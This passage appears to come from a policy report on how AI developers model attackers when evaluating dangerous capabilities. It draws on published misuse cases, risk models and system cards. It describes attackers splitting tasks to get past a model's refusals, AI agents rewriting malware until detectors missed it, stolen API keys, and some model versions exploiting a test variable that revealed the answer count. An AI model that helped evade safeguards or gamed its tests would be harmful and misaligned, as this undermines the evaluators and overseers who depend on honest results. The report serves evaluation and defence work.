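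The attributes also show what it would mean for a test to cover an attacker. The comparison between $e_{\text{attack}}$ and $e_{\text{test}}$ earlier treated effort as a single number. Suppose instead that an attacker has resources $a_1, \dots, a_6$ and that the evaluators' test allows for resources $t_1, \dots, t_6$. The test clearly covers the attacker only if

$$a_i \le t_i \quad \text{for every } i = 1, \dots, 6.$$

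If evaluators have more money but less time than the attacker, their test may or may not be enough. Money can sometimes replace time, for instance by paying for more attempts in parallel, but it can't give a beginner six months of practice in a few days. Zhang's tiers allow $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ profiles, so evaluators have to pick a few demanding ones and argue that these cover the rest.

That argument works better for success than for uplift. A team of experts will probably get further than a team of novices, but the model may add less to what the experts could already do. A company that tests only the strongest attackers could miss the people the model helps most, so it needs to test both groups.

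### From a profile to a test

One of Zhang's two worked examples is a small criminal group that wants money, much like the attackers in the hospital case. It has five members and an informal leader. Its members know something about AI, but little about their particular target. Zhang suggests testing whether the model speeds up their research on the target and whether it lets them use methods that would normally need an expert. Zhang also suggests several continuous sessions instead of one. Most of the other conditions of the test follow from the tiers:

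| Attribute | The criminal group | The test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Tier 3: builds workflows around models | Participants who can write their own scaffolds |
| Knowledge | Tier 2: knows the concepts and can follow instructions | People with basic security training and no experience of hospital networks |
| Organisation | Tier 2: five people | Teams of five who divide up the work themselves |
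| Infrastructure | Tier 3: commercial hacking tools and rented servers | The same kinds of tools, on a closed practice network |
| Money | Tier 3: $50,000 to $1 million | A fixed budget for computing and tools |
| Time | Tier 2: a day to a week | One week, over several sessions |

To measure uplift, the company would run the same test with other teams who had the same resources except the model, and compare success rates and times.

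With ten teams in each group, the budgets would come to $1 million at the bottom of the third tier and $20 million at the top. The real cost could be lower because a company can supply its own model cheaply, but that still leaves a choice within a twentyfold range. Zhang warns that evaluators who spend trivial sums may systematically underestimate attackers with moderate or high budgets.

Participants also need time to get used to the test before the clock starts, or they will spend part of the week learning how to log in. The company should be careful not to help too much at this stage. Real criminals don't have to learn the evaluators' software, but they do have to find their way around an unfamiliar hospital network, so the time participants spend doing that should count towards the week.

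Zhang's own coding shows how easily a profile can go wrong. Zhang describes the criminal group's fluency with AI as "intermediate" in the text but puts it in the third tier, "advanced", in the profile. People at the intermediate tier can run their own copy of a model but don't build complex workflows around it, and this scaffolding can greatly change how well a model does. The group also rents its infrastructure, while Zhang reserves the third tier for infrastructure that attackers own and control. A stricter reading would give the participants weaker tools.

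Zhang's other example is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, with access to a shared university laboratory and less than $1,000, but has one to six months. This attacker already has the relevant knowledge and mainly needs help with logistics, so Zhang would use a very different test, recruiting people with doctoral-level training and giving the model planning tasks. Calling both attackers "moderately capable" would hide these differences.

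The two examples also show that attackers don't always have more time than evaluators. The criminal group has a week at most, which fits within even a two-week evaluation window if the company has recruited its participants in advance. But the graduate's project could outlast most outside testers' evaluation windows.

### Rules for matching the attacker

Several frameworks and Appendix 3.2 of the EU's Code of Practice require evaluators to try about as hard as attackers would. Zhang quotes the rules from Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft says resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out to those available to actors". OpenAI aims to approximate the high end of the elicitation it expects from attackers, given the access it expects them to have. Meta aims to model competent, motivated adversaries, taking into account their costs and their access to computing, restricted materials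 and laboratories.

The EU's rule requires evaluators to be as good as the relevant attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. Microsoft's allows a smaller test if the company can estimate what a larger effort would have achieved. OpenAI's covers the most successful attackers rather than typical ones. But the best efforts by amateurs are very different from the best efforts by states, so OpenAI also has to specify which attackers it means.

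Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries" and to estimate informally how much further research would improve the results. It explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science wasn't mature enough to support a precise buffer.

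The new requirement was more relevant than the old one but harder to check. The old figure of one per cent of compute has no particular connection to what attackers spend, and might be far more than a criminal could afford and far less than a state could. But staff could compare the company's tests with the old figures, and they found a shortfall. In a review on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. It also found that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as picking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low.

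In its newer framework, OpenAI also treats the result of any one elicitation effort as a lower bound on what might emerge in real use, and adds a safety margin. The right margin still depends on the attacker, because a state with a year could improve on the result much more than a hobbyist with a weekend.

Outside reviewers have been unimpressed by companies' justifications for these rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* grades twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. It gave one framework the 50% mentioned earlier for justifying its match to attackers, but overall scores were lower, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 39%.

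The reviewers based their standards on demanding industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores aren't surprising for a young field. They also graded written frameworks, and a company may test more carefully than its framework requires. The scores are better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies match attackers' resources in testing than that companies don't.

### Can anyone check a matching rule?

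Zhang argues that a company can't be held to a realistic standard unless the standard specifies an attacker. Otherwise, realism becomes "a free-floating aspiration rather than a checkable criterion". Suppose one company gives twenty students a weekend with its model and another gives twenty students three months. Both could truthfully claim to have tested for a "low-skilled actor", and their results would look comparable even though they weren't.

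The same problem affects tests without human participants. Zhang asks whether evaluators should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and about a 63% chance in a hundred. If the company had set its threshold at 50%, whether the model passed would depend only on how many attempts the company assumed an attacker would make. At $10 an attempt, a hundred attempts would cost $1,000, which most criminals could afford.

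One of the two main reasons for a company to keep its profiles vague is that exact profiles could help attackers. Zhang accepts that secrecy about evaluations may reduce the risk of spreading dangerous information, and would redact some details from public reports. This is a good reason to withhold the tasks, or a list of the steps where the model nearly succeeded, but a much weaker reason to withhold a budget and a length of time. A criminal group that learned a company had tested for an attack by five people over one week would know that a larger effort was untested, but not what to do with the extra people. One company, Magic, published its figures in 2024.

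False precision is a more serious worry. Nobody knows whether the next attacker will have three months and $1 million, and a company that tests for exactly those resources might overlook attackers with six months. The slips in Zhang's examples suggest that people will also disagree about which tier an attacker belongs in.

But a profile can be useful even if it doesn't forecast attackers accurately, because it records the conditions under which the company tested the model, and outsiders can then argue that those conditions were too easy. If intelligence agencies find that real attackers typically spend a year, then a three-month test fell short. If the company had said only that it tested for a "well-resourced" attacker, no finding about real attackers could show that the test was inadequate. Companies can also give ranges where they are unsure, as Zhang's scheme allows. The worry about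 false precision is therefore mostly a reason to use ranges and several profiles, and only a weak reason to use undefined labels.

A company could also keep the most sensitive details private and still let someone check them. Zhang proposes that developers put all six attributes in their frameworks and explain in each model's published report how the tests addressed them. An independent body would check that the tests fitted the profiles and keep a public register. Zhang compares the register to those in which medical researchers and economists record their plans before they see their results. The timing matters because a company that chooses its attacker after seeing the results can choose one whom the model didn't help.

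Another approach is to compare evaluators with real people instead of a written attacker profile. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran from April to September.

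A company can fail this matching rule, since the outsiders might have found more than it did. The rule is a limited model for capability evaluations because it measures the ability to get past safeguards around biological weapons, not the ability to get the most out of a model that has stopped refusing. It also compares the company with bounty hunters rather than a state. Anthropic described the goal as a step towards staying ahead of state-sponsored teams, but it has no such team to compare itself with.

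Developers of open-weight models have the most need to describe the attackers they assume, but they have published the least about them. Zhang notes that major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not said whom they are worried about. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can tighten its safeguards if it finds that it underestimated attackers, but released weights can't be taken back. Open-weight developers therefore have to account for anyone who downloads the model years later, with better scaffolds and cheaper computing than any evaluator had on release day.

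## How skilled, funded and patient are real misusers of AI?

AI companies publish reports on the people they catch misusing their models, so outsiders can compare the attackers described in safety frameworks with real ones. Most of the people caught seem to have had modest resources. A few worked for weeks or months, sometimes in teams, and some of these had links to governments. Their own money often mattered little, because several stole the computing they used.

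### Who gets caught?

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in which Anthropic staff analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted each account's activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

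Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds had it develop malware, but only 6.5% used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. That group's average risk score was 56, compared with 47 for the whole sample. Four in five accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for having the model write and run programs. A company that assumes low-skilled attackers only type questions into a chat window would therefore be wrong about most of these accounts.

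Skill was a poor guide to risk. Guru and colleagues found that it correlated with the rest of the risk score at only r = 0.28, accounting for about 8% of the variation. But the analysts presumably judged skill partly from work that Claude had helped to produce, and a beginner with good AI-written malware can look like a professional, so we may not learn much from this figure about how capable these people were without Claude.

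The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this rise, but they also saw more people with low or moderate skills using the model in live attacks.

Other companies' reports describe a similar change. OpenAI (2025) reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted over 40 networks since February 2024, and found that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" without gaining new offensive abilities. It also described one attacker, a Russian-speaking malware developer, who managed several accounts at once. In May 2026 Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still listed research and troubleshooting as attackers' most common uses of AI, much as for ordinary users. But Google also caught a North Korean group sending thousands of repetitive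 prompts to analyse known software flaws and test ways of exploiting them.

In September, Google cautioned that attackers had not yet reached fully autonomous hacking, CyberInsider reports. One China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that would explore a target by itself, but did not succeed. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold" and described attackers deploying autonomous systems of several AI agents. OpenAI's 2025 conclusion probably no longer describes what attackers can do in 2026.

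Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the fullest accounts of individual attackers. It covers people the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

| Case | People | State link | Known length of use | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Separate criminals, at least one with careless security | None reported | About three weeks on one stolen key | Explored networks and extracted data |
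| Political hacktivist | One person | None reported | A month | Wrote tools, found ways in, sorted stolen data |
| Changsha group | Several people, including two undergraduates | Collected material that matched state intelligence priorities | Not given, but one project ran for at least a month | Searched for software flaws and ran attacks in parallel |
| Russian espionage group | Experienced operators, number unknown | Russian state | Not given | Rebuilt malware, ran phishing, sorted stolen data |
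| Weapons cell in Yemen | Engineers with access to hardware | Not stated | Not given | Did the work of software engineers |
| Bird flu researcher | One scientist at a credible institution | Not stated | Several weeks | Gave mostly clerical help |

Anthropic does not claim that the bird flu researcher intended harm. The company withheld the names and locations of the scientists in its biology cases because publishing them could endanger working researchers.

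### A thief with ten rented servers

ShinyHunters is a loose criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One suspected affiliate, a French speaker who used the name frkoo, rented ten servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. That search and a second one, of the code-sharing site GitHub, gave frkoo the access used in most of the confirmed breaches. The same person also sold stolen payment card records through an online shop.

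Anthropic found that frkoo had exposed a server address, several access tokens and a set of login details, which a careful professional would not have done. A few years ago, someone this careless would probably have struggled to run an operation on this scale alone.

It is harder to say how much of the scale came from AI. Anyone with some programming experience can download and scan apps in bulk, and frkoo used an existing scanner for part of the job. Claude probably mattered more after a key had given the criminals access to a network. According to Anthropic, they often didn't understand the systems they had entered, so they gave the model a general goal, such as retrieving certain data, and let it work out the details. AI agents did nearly all the work when another affiliate took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

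Criminals with smaller operations were already using Claude by August 2025, when Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and services that created fake identities. None of these required a large team or a long campaign.

### Two undergraduates in Changsha

Magic assumed the attacker would be a talented undergraduate, and Anthropic has now caught a group of real attackers that included two undergraduates. Both were studying at a school of computer and communication engineering in Hunan, China. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

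The group targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. It took students' personal data from an education company, got into a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had AI agents look for flaws in security products, write code to exploit them and test the code on copies of the products in a lab. One of these projects found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. The group also found several previously unknown flaws in a major product that detects intruders, and confirmed them in its own lab.

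Some of this work continued while the students were away. The agents kept records of targets, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so each session could start where the last one ended. An attacker with a setup like this can run a six-month campaign while working on it only part of that time. A study that gives participants the same number of working hours but only a few days might miss much of what the attacker could do.

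These students were plainly stronger than average, and Anthropic did not estimate what they spent. The group also had several members, whereas Magic's attacker works alone. Still, they are good evidence that Magic was right to worry about undergraduates.

### States that already had the skills

The Russian group in the table needed less help with skills. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group with ties to the Russian state. The group in the table targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole email from officials and drone manufacturers. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and used that access to reach guests' devices. Microsoft described the Wi-Fi campaign in its own report in July 2026.

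In the past, a security company that learned to recognise an attacker's malware could force the attacker to spend weeks replacing it. This group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the code until they no longer did. The human operators mainly stepped in to improve the agents' instructions. Claude saved them labour on a job they already knew how to do, so an evaluation that only tested whether the model knew something the operators didn't would have missed most of the help it gave them.

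Guru and colleagues gave the maximum risk score of 100 to an earlier state-linked campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. Their scaffold distinguished them from these accounts. It connected Claude Code to ordinary open-source hacking tools and let it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next.

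That advantage didn't last. In the spring of 2026, the lone hacktivist in the table was directing a similar set of agents against European political parties, media and think tanks. By then, anyone could download public frameworks that reproduced much of the same scaffolding. The hacktivist got into at least 14 of 42 targets, exploited a previously undocumented flaw, and built a search engine that finds a political movement's supporters by name. Companies that reserve good scaffolds for the "state" attacker in their evaluations may therefore have to give them to the "individual" attacker within about half a year.

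### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They had spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered developer tool and Binance's own AI tools, according to the company's account in Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) reports that an employee's compromised computer was part of the route. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) identifies the hackers as North Korean. *The Record* reported in November that the FBI also blamed North Korea.

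People disagree about how much AI contributed to the theft. In Binance's account, the victim's internal AI tool played an important part. The security executive Ori Segal argued in *The Jerusalem Post* that this tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. On this view, the important fact is that the victim had AI, whether or not the attackers did.

Segal is probably right that the long preparation would have looked familiar ten years ago. But a familiar attack can still depend on one new step, and the public accounts don't show whether the hackers could have reached the money without the AI tool. Even if the tool was essential, pre-release tests of what a model can do for an attacker would not have found the problem, because the danger came from the access Binance had given its own tool.

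The theft is better evidence about patience. These hackers prepared for months, longer than any of METR's known evaluation windows. They stole more than 600 times the $10 million threshold for Zhang's top funding tier. Even if they can spend only a small part of that money, they can afford another long attempt.

### Stolen computing

Attackers can get a lot of computing power without much money. Software usually connects to a commercial model with an API key, a code that identifies which customer to bill. A thief who copies the key can use the model at the customer's expense, and the provider sees what looks like the customer's traffic.

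Anthropic found that the hacktivist ran an entire month-long campaign on stolen keys. The ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's key during an attack and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. Google's May report describes a cheaper method, in which attackers register accounts automatically and move from one free trial to the next.

So a budget in dollars may understate what an attacker can do. Someone in Zhang's lowest tier, with less than $1,000, might use computing that would cost an honest customer far more. Companies that set a budget for their assumed attacker should also state an amount of computing.

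Some attackers also want the access that evaluators have. A Russian-speaking criminal group that had previously broken into hotel booking sites tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then attacked about thirty other AI companies in roughly four days. It was looking for a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all failed. The attempt is still a reason for outside evaluators to treat their own accounts as targets.

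### What attackers spent before AI

Older records suggest that most attackers are poor and some are patient, but the records don't measure how long a person would spend working with a model.

In 2015 Emilie Oftedal, a Norwegian researcher, studied the finances of 40 jihadist cells that had plotted attacks in Western Europe. She estimated that about three-quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000 to prepare. The estimate mostly reflects bombings and shootings, which are cheap, and leaves out plots that nobody discovered. It is a good guide to what a small extremist cell can raise, but not to what a biological or chemical weapon would cost.

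Brent Smith and colleagues studied how terrorists prepare and found that the middle half of planning times ran from roughly 20 to 95 days. The EU's example of a 20-business-day evaluation lasts about 28 calendar days, which is longer than at least a quarter of these plots, but another quarter lasted more than three times as long as the evaluation would. However, investigators can only count from the first preparation they know about, and terrorists don't spend every day of a plot on its hardest step, so someone who planned for 95 days might have needed a model for only two of them.

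The usual figure for hackers comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. In the intrusions it investigated in 2025, the median time between break-in and discovery was 14 days. This depends at least as much on the victim's alertness as on the attacker's patience, though people often read it as a measure of patience. A spy caught on the fourteenth day might have wanted to stay for years, while a ransomware gang announces itself as soon as it is ready. The figure also leaves out preparation before the break-in and intrusions that nobody noticed.

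AI could make these times even less useful. Anthropic describes breaches that took two to three hours. *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* (Woollacott, 2026) covers Google's September findings, including a case where attackers took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign to steal login details. An impatient attacker with agents may now get as far as a patient one did before, and a patient attacker can make many more attempts.

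Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is the best-known example of a private group with money and time. By a common estimate, it spent about $30 million making sarin, a nerve agent. It had university-trained chemists and worked on the programme for about two years before releasing the gas on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The attack killed 13 people. The plant the sect built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly.

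Aum resembles the "well-resourced team" in Anthropic's framework more than Oftedal's cells. It shows that such private groups can exist, though one sect is little evidence of how common they are. Aum's money and patience didn't remove the practical problems of production. A threat model has to address questions like whether a good AI model would have solved those problems for Aum, which can't be inferred from the sect's budget.

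### Who is missing from the reports?

A provider can report a misuser only if the person uses its service, the provider detects the misuse and someone decides to write about it. If there are $n_i$ attackers of type $i$, a share $u_i$ of them use the service, the provider detects a share $d_i$ of those, and it publishes a share $r_i$ of what it detects, then the number of published cases is

$$n_i \times u_i \times d_i \times r_i.$$

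A provider's bans can understate the share of attackers who are skilled, while its published cases overstate it. Suppose there are 900 unskilled attackers and 100 skilled ones. All the unskilled attackers use the provider's service, and it detects and bans half of them, or 450. Half of the skilled attackers run open-weight models themselves instead, and the provider detects and bans a tenth of the other 50, or 5. Skilled attackers are then 10% of the population but about 1% of the banned accounts. If the provider writes up all 5 of them and only 9 of the unskilled attackers it banned, skilled attackers make up about 36% of its published cases.

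Guru and colleagues also kept only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue of techniques, so their sample is more likely to miss people who asked a few careful questions and left.

There are signs that AI companies miss important attackers when they look only through their own users' conversations. In May, Google reported the first case it had identified of criminals using AI to find an unknown software flaw and write an exploit for it. They planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, which included textbook formatting and an invented severity score. It didn't think its own Gemini model was involved, so looking only through its own users' conversations would not have uncovered the case.

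Attackers also move between models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different ones at different stages of an operation. A China-based researcher who built software for jamming and targeting air defences ran a private model alongside Claude. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, an unauthorised service for scientists in countries where Claude isn't available used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each provider then sees only the part of the work that its own safeguards allow.

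The reports probably understate patience too. When Anthropic bans someone after three weeks, that is only how long the person went undetected, and they might have continued for months. The operator of the service for scientists returned within days of a ban. Some of these people also took a while to start. The freelancers in Russia who tried to build a swarm of attack drones opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but began the project only in mid-May.

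All the hacking cases in Anthropic's report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have kept attackers out, or the attackers who got through may have been better at hiding. Either way, the reports describe misuse of models weaker than the strongest ones evaluators now have to test.

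### Does AI help weak attackers more than strong ones?

Risk modelling gives another way to study this, one that doesn't depend on who gets caught. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, with attackers ranging across RAND's tiers. In simplified form, each model calculates the expected harm in a year as

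$$R = N \times f \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is how many attacks each one attempts, $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ is the damage from a success.

Murray and colleagues first used past cases and threat data to estimate each number for a world with little or no use of AI. They then estimated how the numbers would change if attackers had models with given scores on two hacking benchmarks. Nine security experts did this for one of the nine attacks, in two rounds with a discussion in between. For the other eight, the researchers used language models to simulate experts and had one human expert look for implausible answers. A computer simulation then drew many possible values for each factor and combined them into a range of possible harm.

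With the best AI systems of the time, estimated risk rose for seven of the nine attacks. It rose significantly further when the researchers assumed a model that could reliably do every task in both benchmarks. But AI did not consistently help either weaker or stronger attackers more, and none of the four factors explained most of the increase. AI increased the number of attackers in some cases and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others.

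A made-up example shows why the question may not have a single answer. Suppose 1,000 amateurs each attempt two attacks a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage with each success. Their expected damage is $1 million a year. Ten professionals also attempt two attacks each a year, but they succeed 10% of the time and cause $5 million of damage with each success, so their expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of amateurs, it adds $1 million. If it raises the professionals' success rate from 10% to 12%, it adds $2 million. The amateurs' damage doubles and the professionals' rises by only a fifth, but most of the extra damage comes from the professionals.

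Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as how many attackers there would be, than about the chance of success, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts often predicted less uplift than the human ones, so the estimates from eight of the nine models may be too low. The figures also date from 2025, and attackers now have much better AI models.

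The absence of a pattern is more believable than any of the figures, partly because Guru and colleagues similarly found that skill was only weakly related to risk in real accounts. The two results have different weaknesses, since the first comes from people's guesses about attackers in general and the second from attackers whom one company happened to catch. Together they add to the case for testing both novices and experts.

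### Which assumed attackers look wrong?

For hacking, many of the assumed attackers look too weak. OpenAI's and Amazon's frameworks reasonably describe novices or people with undergraduate knowledge, but don't give them agents, stolen computing or a month to work. The observed attackers had all three. Zhang's example of a criminal group also looks wrong in places. It has five members, at least $50,000 and no more than a week, while the hacktivist was one person who spent a month and didn't pay for the model. A company could correct this cheaply by testing fewer people for longer and giving them the public scaffolds that attackers already use.

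Frameworks are right to include states among the most capable attackers, and the Binance theft suggests that some frameworks should allow for months of preparation. AI providers' reports can't establish the upper limit of what states can do, because the best state hackers are the least likely to appear in them.

The threat models for biological weapons are mostly untested. The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI are about novices, but Anthropic's five published cases all involve trained scientists or services that supplied them. When the company searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. These scientists resemble the experts in Anthropic's higher threshold more than novices, although nobody has shown that any of them wanted to make a weapon.

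Novices may still be dangerous. Few people want to cause a pandemic, so a company could watch its users for years without catching one who does, and a single success could be disastrous. Novices who try may also run into the safeguards early and leave little to report. But the reports suggest that evaluators should pay more attention to trained people who want to save time. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models and got mostly clerical help. Another user had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research, including the hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour.

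Anthropic's September report has no section on chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Aum shows that a rich private group can try to make a chemical weapon, but public misuse reports contain almost no evidence that evaluators can use to check their assumptions about such a group today.

Influence campaigns had plenty of people and output but achieved little because they struggled to find an audience, and a model that writes faster doesn't solve that problem. Anthropic caught a French advertising company that had published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites and had more than 250 fake accounts to comment on them. Most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little response from real readers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people who used ChatGPT to write posts, automate logins and polish their work reports, which suggests that they reported to managers.

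Conventional weapons are the clearest gap in most safety frameworks, which set thresholds for hacking and for CBRN weapons. The frameworks therefore include no assumed attacker to compare with the cell in Yemen. Its members already had hardware and expertise, and they used several copies of Claude as a team of programmers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Claude blocked many of their requests, but they split up the work and hid its purpose. They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why it had failed.

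## Does pursuing one goal give attackers an advantage over evaluators with many risks to test?

The weapons cell in Yemen wanted help with guidance software and could spend all its time on that. Evaluators have to test each new model for many kinds of harm, so they may spend only a little time on each. This gives attackers an advantage, but a smaller one than the difference in time suggests, because an attacker has to get every step of an attack right.

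### How much do evaluators have to cover?

Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model in the first three days of September 2026, along with a system card, which reports on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers three categories of severe risk with 21 named evaluations. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, in seven areas ranging from hacking to the model's own welfare. The two companies' tests for severe risks compare as follows:

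| Risk | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 10 evaluations, two of them for the last time | 7, including exercises with human experts |
| Hacking | 6, plus attacks on real software that experts supervised | 4 |
| Automated AI research | 5 | An internal benchmark, measures of research speed and outside tests by METR |

The same release cycle also included tests for jailbreaks, bias, dishonesty and bad advice to people in distress. Anthropic's chapter on the model's general usefulness has another 18 headings.

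The companies checked fewer different things than the number of tests suggests. Four of OpenAI's ten biology evaluations cover troubleshooting laboratory work, and the other six cover biological design. Both companies also used ExploitBench and ExploitGym for hacking, a virology test from the nonprofit SecureBio, and a design test from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Sharing tests saves work, but if a shared test leaves out a route to harm, both companies may miss it.

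Evaluators also have to keep their tests useful, which an attacker with one goal doesn't have to do. For Astra, OpenAI dropped three older hacking evaluations, at least two because recent models had become too good for them. It also replaced two biology evaluations and is considering retiring two more. One of the replaced tests had a variable whose name revealed how many of the answers were right, and some versions of the model detected this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) came out ten weeks after the 5.1 models, so the company's evaluators soon had another model to test.

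### What does concentration buy?

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that twenty testers have 20 working days before a release. That gives them 400 person-days. If they have to cover 40 pathways, each a different route to some serious harm, and divide their time equally, each pathway gets 10 person-days. Three attackers then work on one pathway for six months, or 130 working days, which comes to 390 person-days. The two sides put in nearly the same total effort, but on the attackers' chosen pathway the ratio is

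$$\frac{3 \times 130}{(20 \times 20)/40} = \frac{390}{10} = 39.$$

Sensible evaluators wouldn't divide their time equally. If they spent half of it on the four most dangerous pathways, each of those would get 50 person-days, and the attackers' advantage on them would fall to about eightfold. But the other 36 pathways would get less than six person-days each, and an attacker who chose one of them would have a 70-fold advantage. Evaluators therefore gain from concentrating their time only if they can guess what attackers will try, whereas attackers can choose a pathway after reading the system card.

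Person-days are also a poor measure of effort when the model carries out most of the work. The security lab Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a few hardened targets, including a web browser, and gave it web access and up to 64 subagents (copies that work on parts of the task). After 29 hours, Astra broke into a version of the browser that turned out to lack some of its normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

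The comparison wasn't controlled, because Irregular used different targets and no public internet, and the two teams may have defined "hardened" differently. Still, if testers had stopped the browser run after a day, they would have recorded a failure. The run also needed very little human labour, because OpenAI had forbidden its experts to give the model any ideas. For a task like this, evaluators can get much of an attacker's depth by paying for computing, so a 39-fold gap in person-days may matter little.

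People still contribute much more in biology than in hacking, so an attacker's extra months of human work probably count for more there. Anthropic staff scientists who tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its mistakes, while others tended to carry them forward.

### A hundred attackers with a small chance each

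Evaluators also have to worry about how many people will try. Suppose 100 groups each attempt an attack with a model's help, and each has a 2% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

This is why it isn't enough for evaluators to match a typical attacker.

Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers face many of the same obstacles. They use the same model, run into the same safeguards and may need the same scarce materials. They may also get the same bad advice. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 kept returning to the same design however they prompted it. If that design doesn't work, everyone who relies on it will fail.

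To see how much this matters, suppose there is an 80% chance that some shared obstacle defeats all 100 groups. If there is no such obstacle, each group has a 10% chance. Each group's overall chance is still 2%, but the chance that anyone succeeds is now

$$0.2 \times (1 - 0.9^{100}) \approx 0.20.$$

The shared obstacle cuts the risk of at least one success from 87% to 20%, but the expected number of successes is two in both cases. Independent attempts usually produce one or a few successes. With the shared obstacle, there are usually none and occasionally about ten, so if one attacker gets through, others probably can too.

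Nobody knows how correlated real attempts would be, but evaluators can get some idea by looking at why their own attempts fail. If ten testers all get stuck at the same place, an eleventh probably will too, but if they fail for different reasons, a lucky attacker might avoid all of them. Astra's failures on Irregular's challenges were partly of the first kind. It solved 38% of the full set but none of the seven in the "Elite" category, so repeating the same attempts on those seven would probably achieve little.

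### An attacker has to complete every step

Attackers have a disadvantage of their own. Suppose an attack has six steps and the attacker has a 70% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all six is

$$0.7^6 \approx 0.12.$$

So an attacker who is fairly good at everything will still fail about seven times in eight. Anthropic similarly describes making chemical and biological weapons as a long, failure-prone process, often with many bottlenecks.

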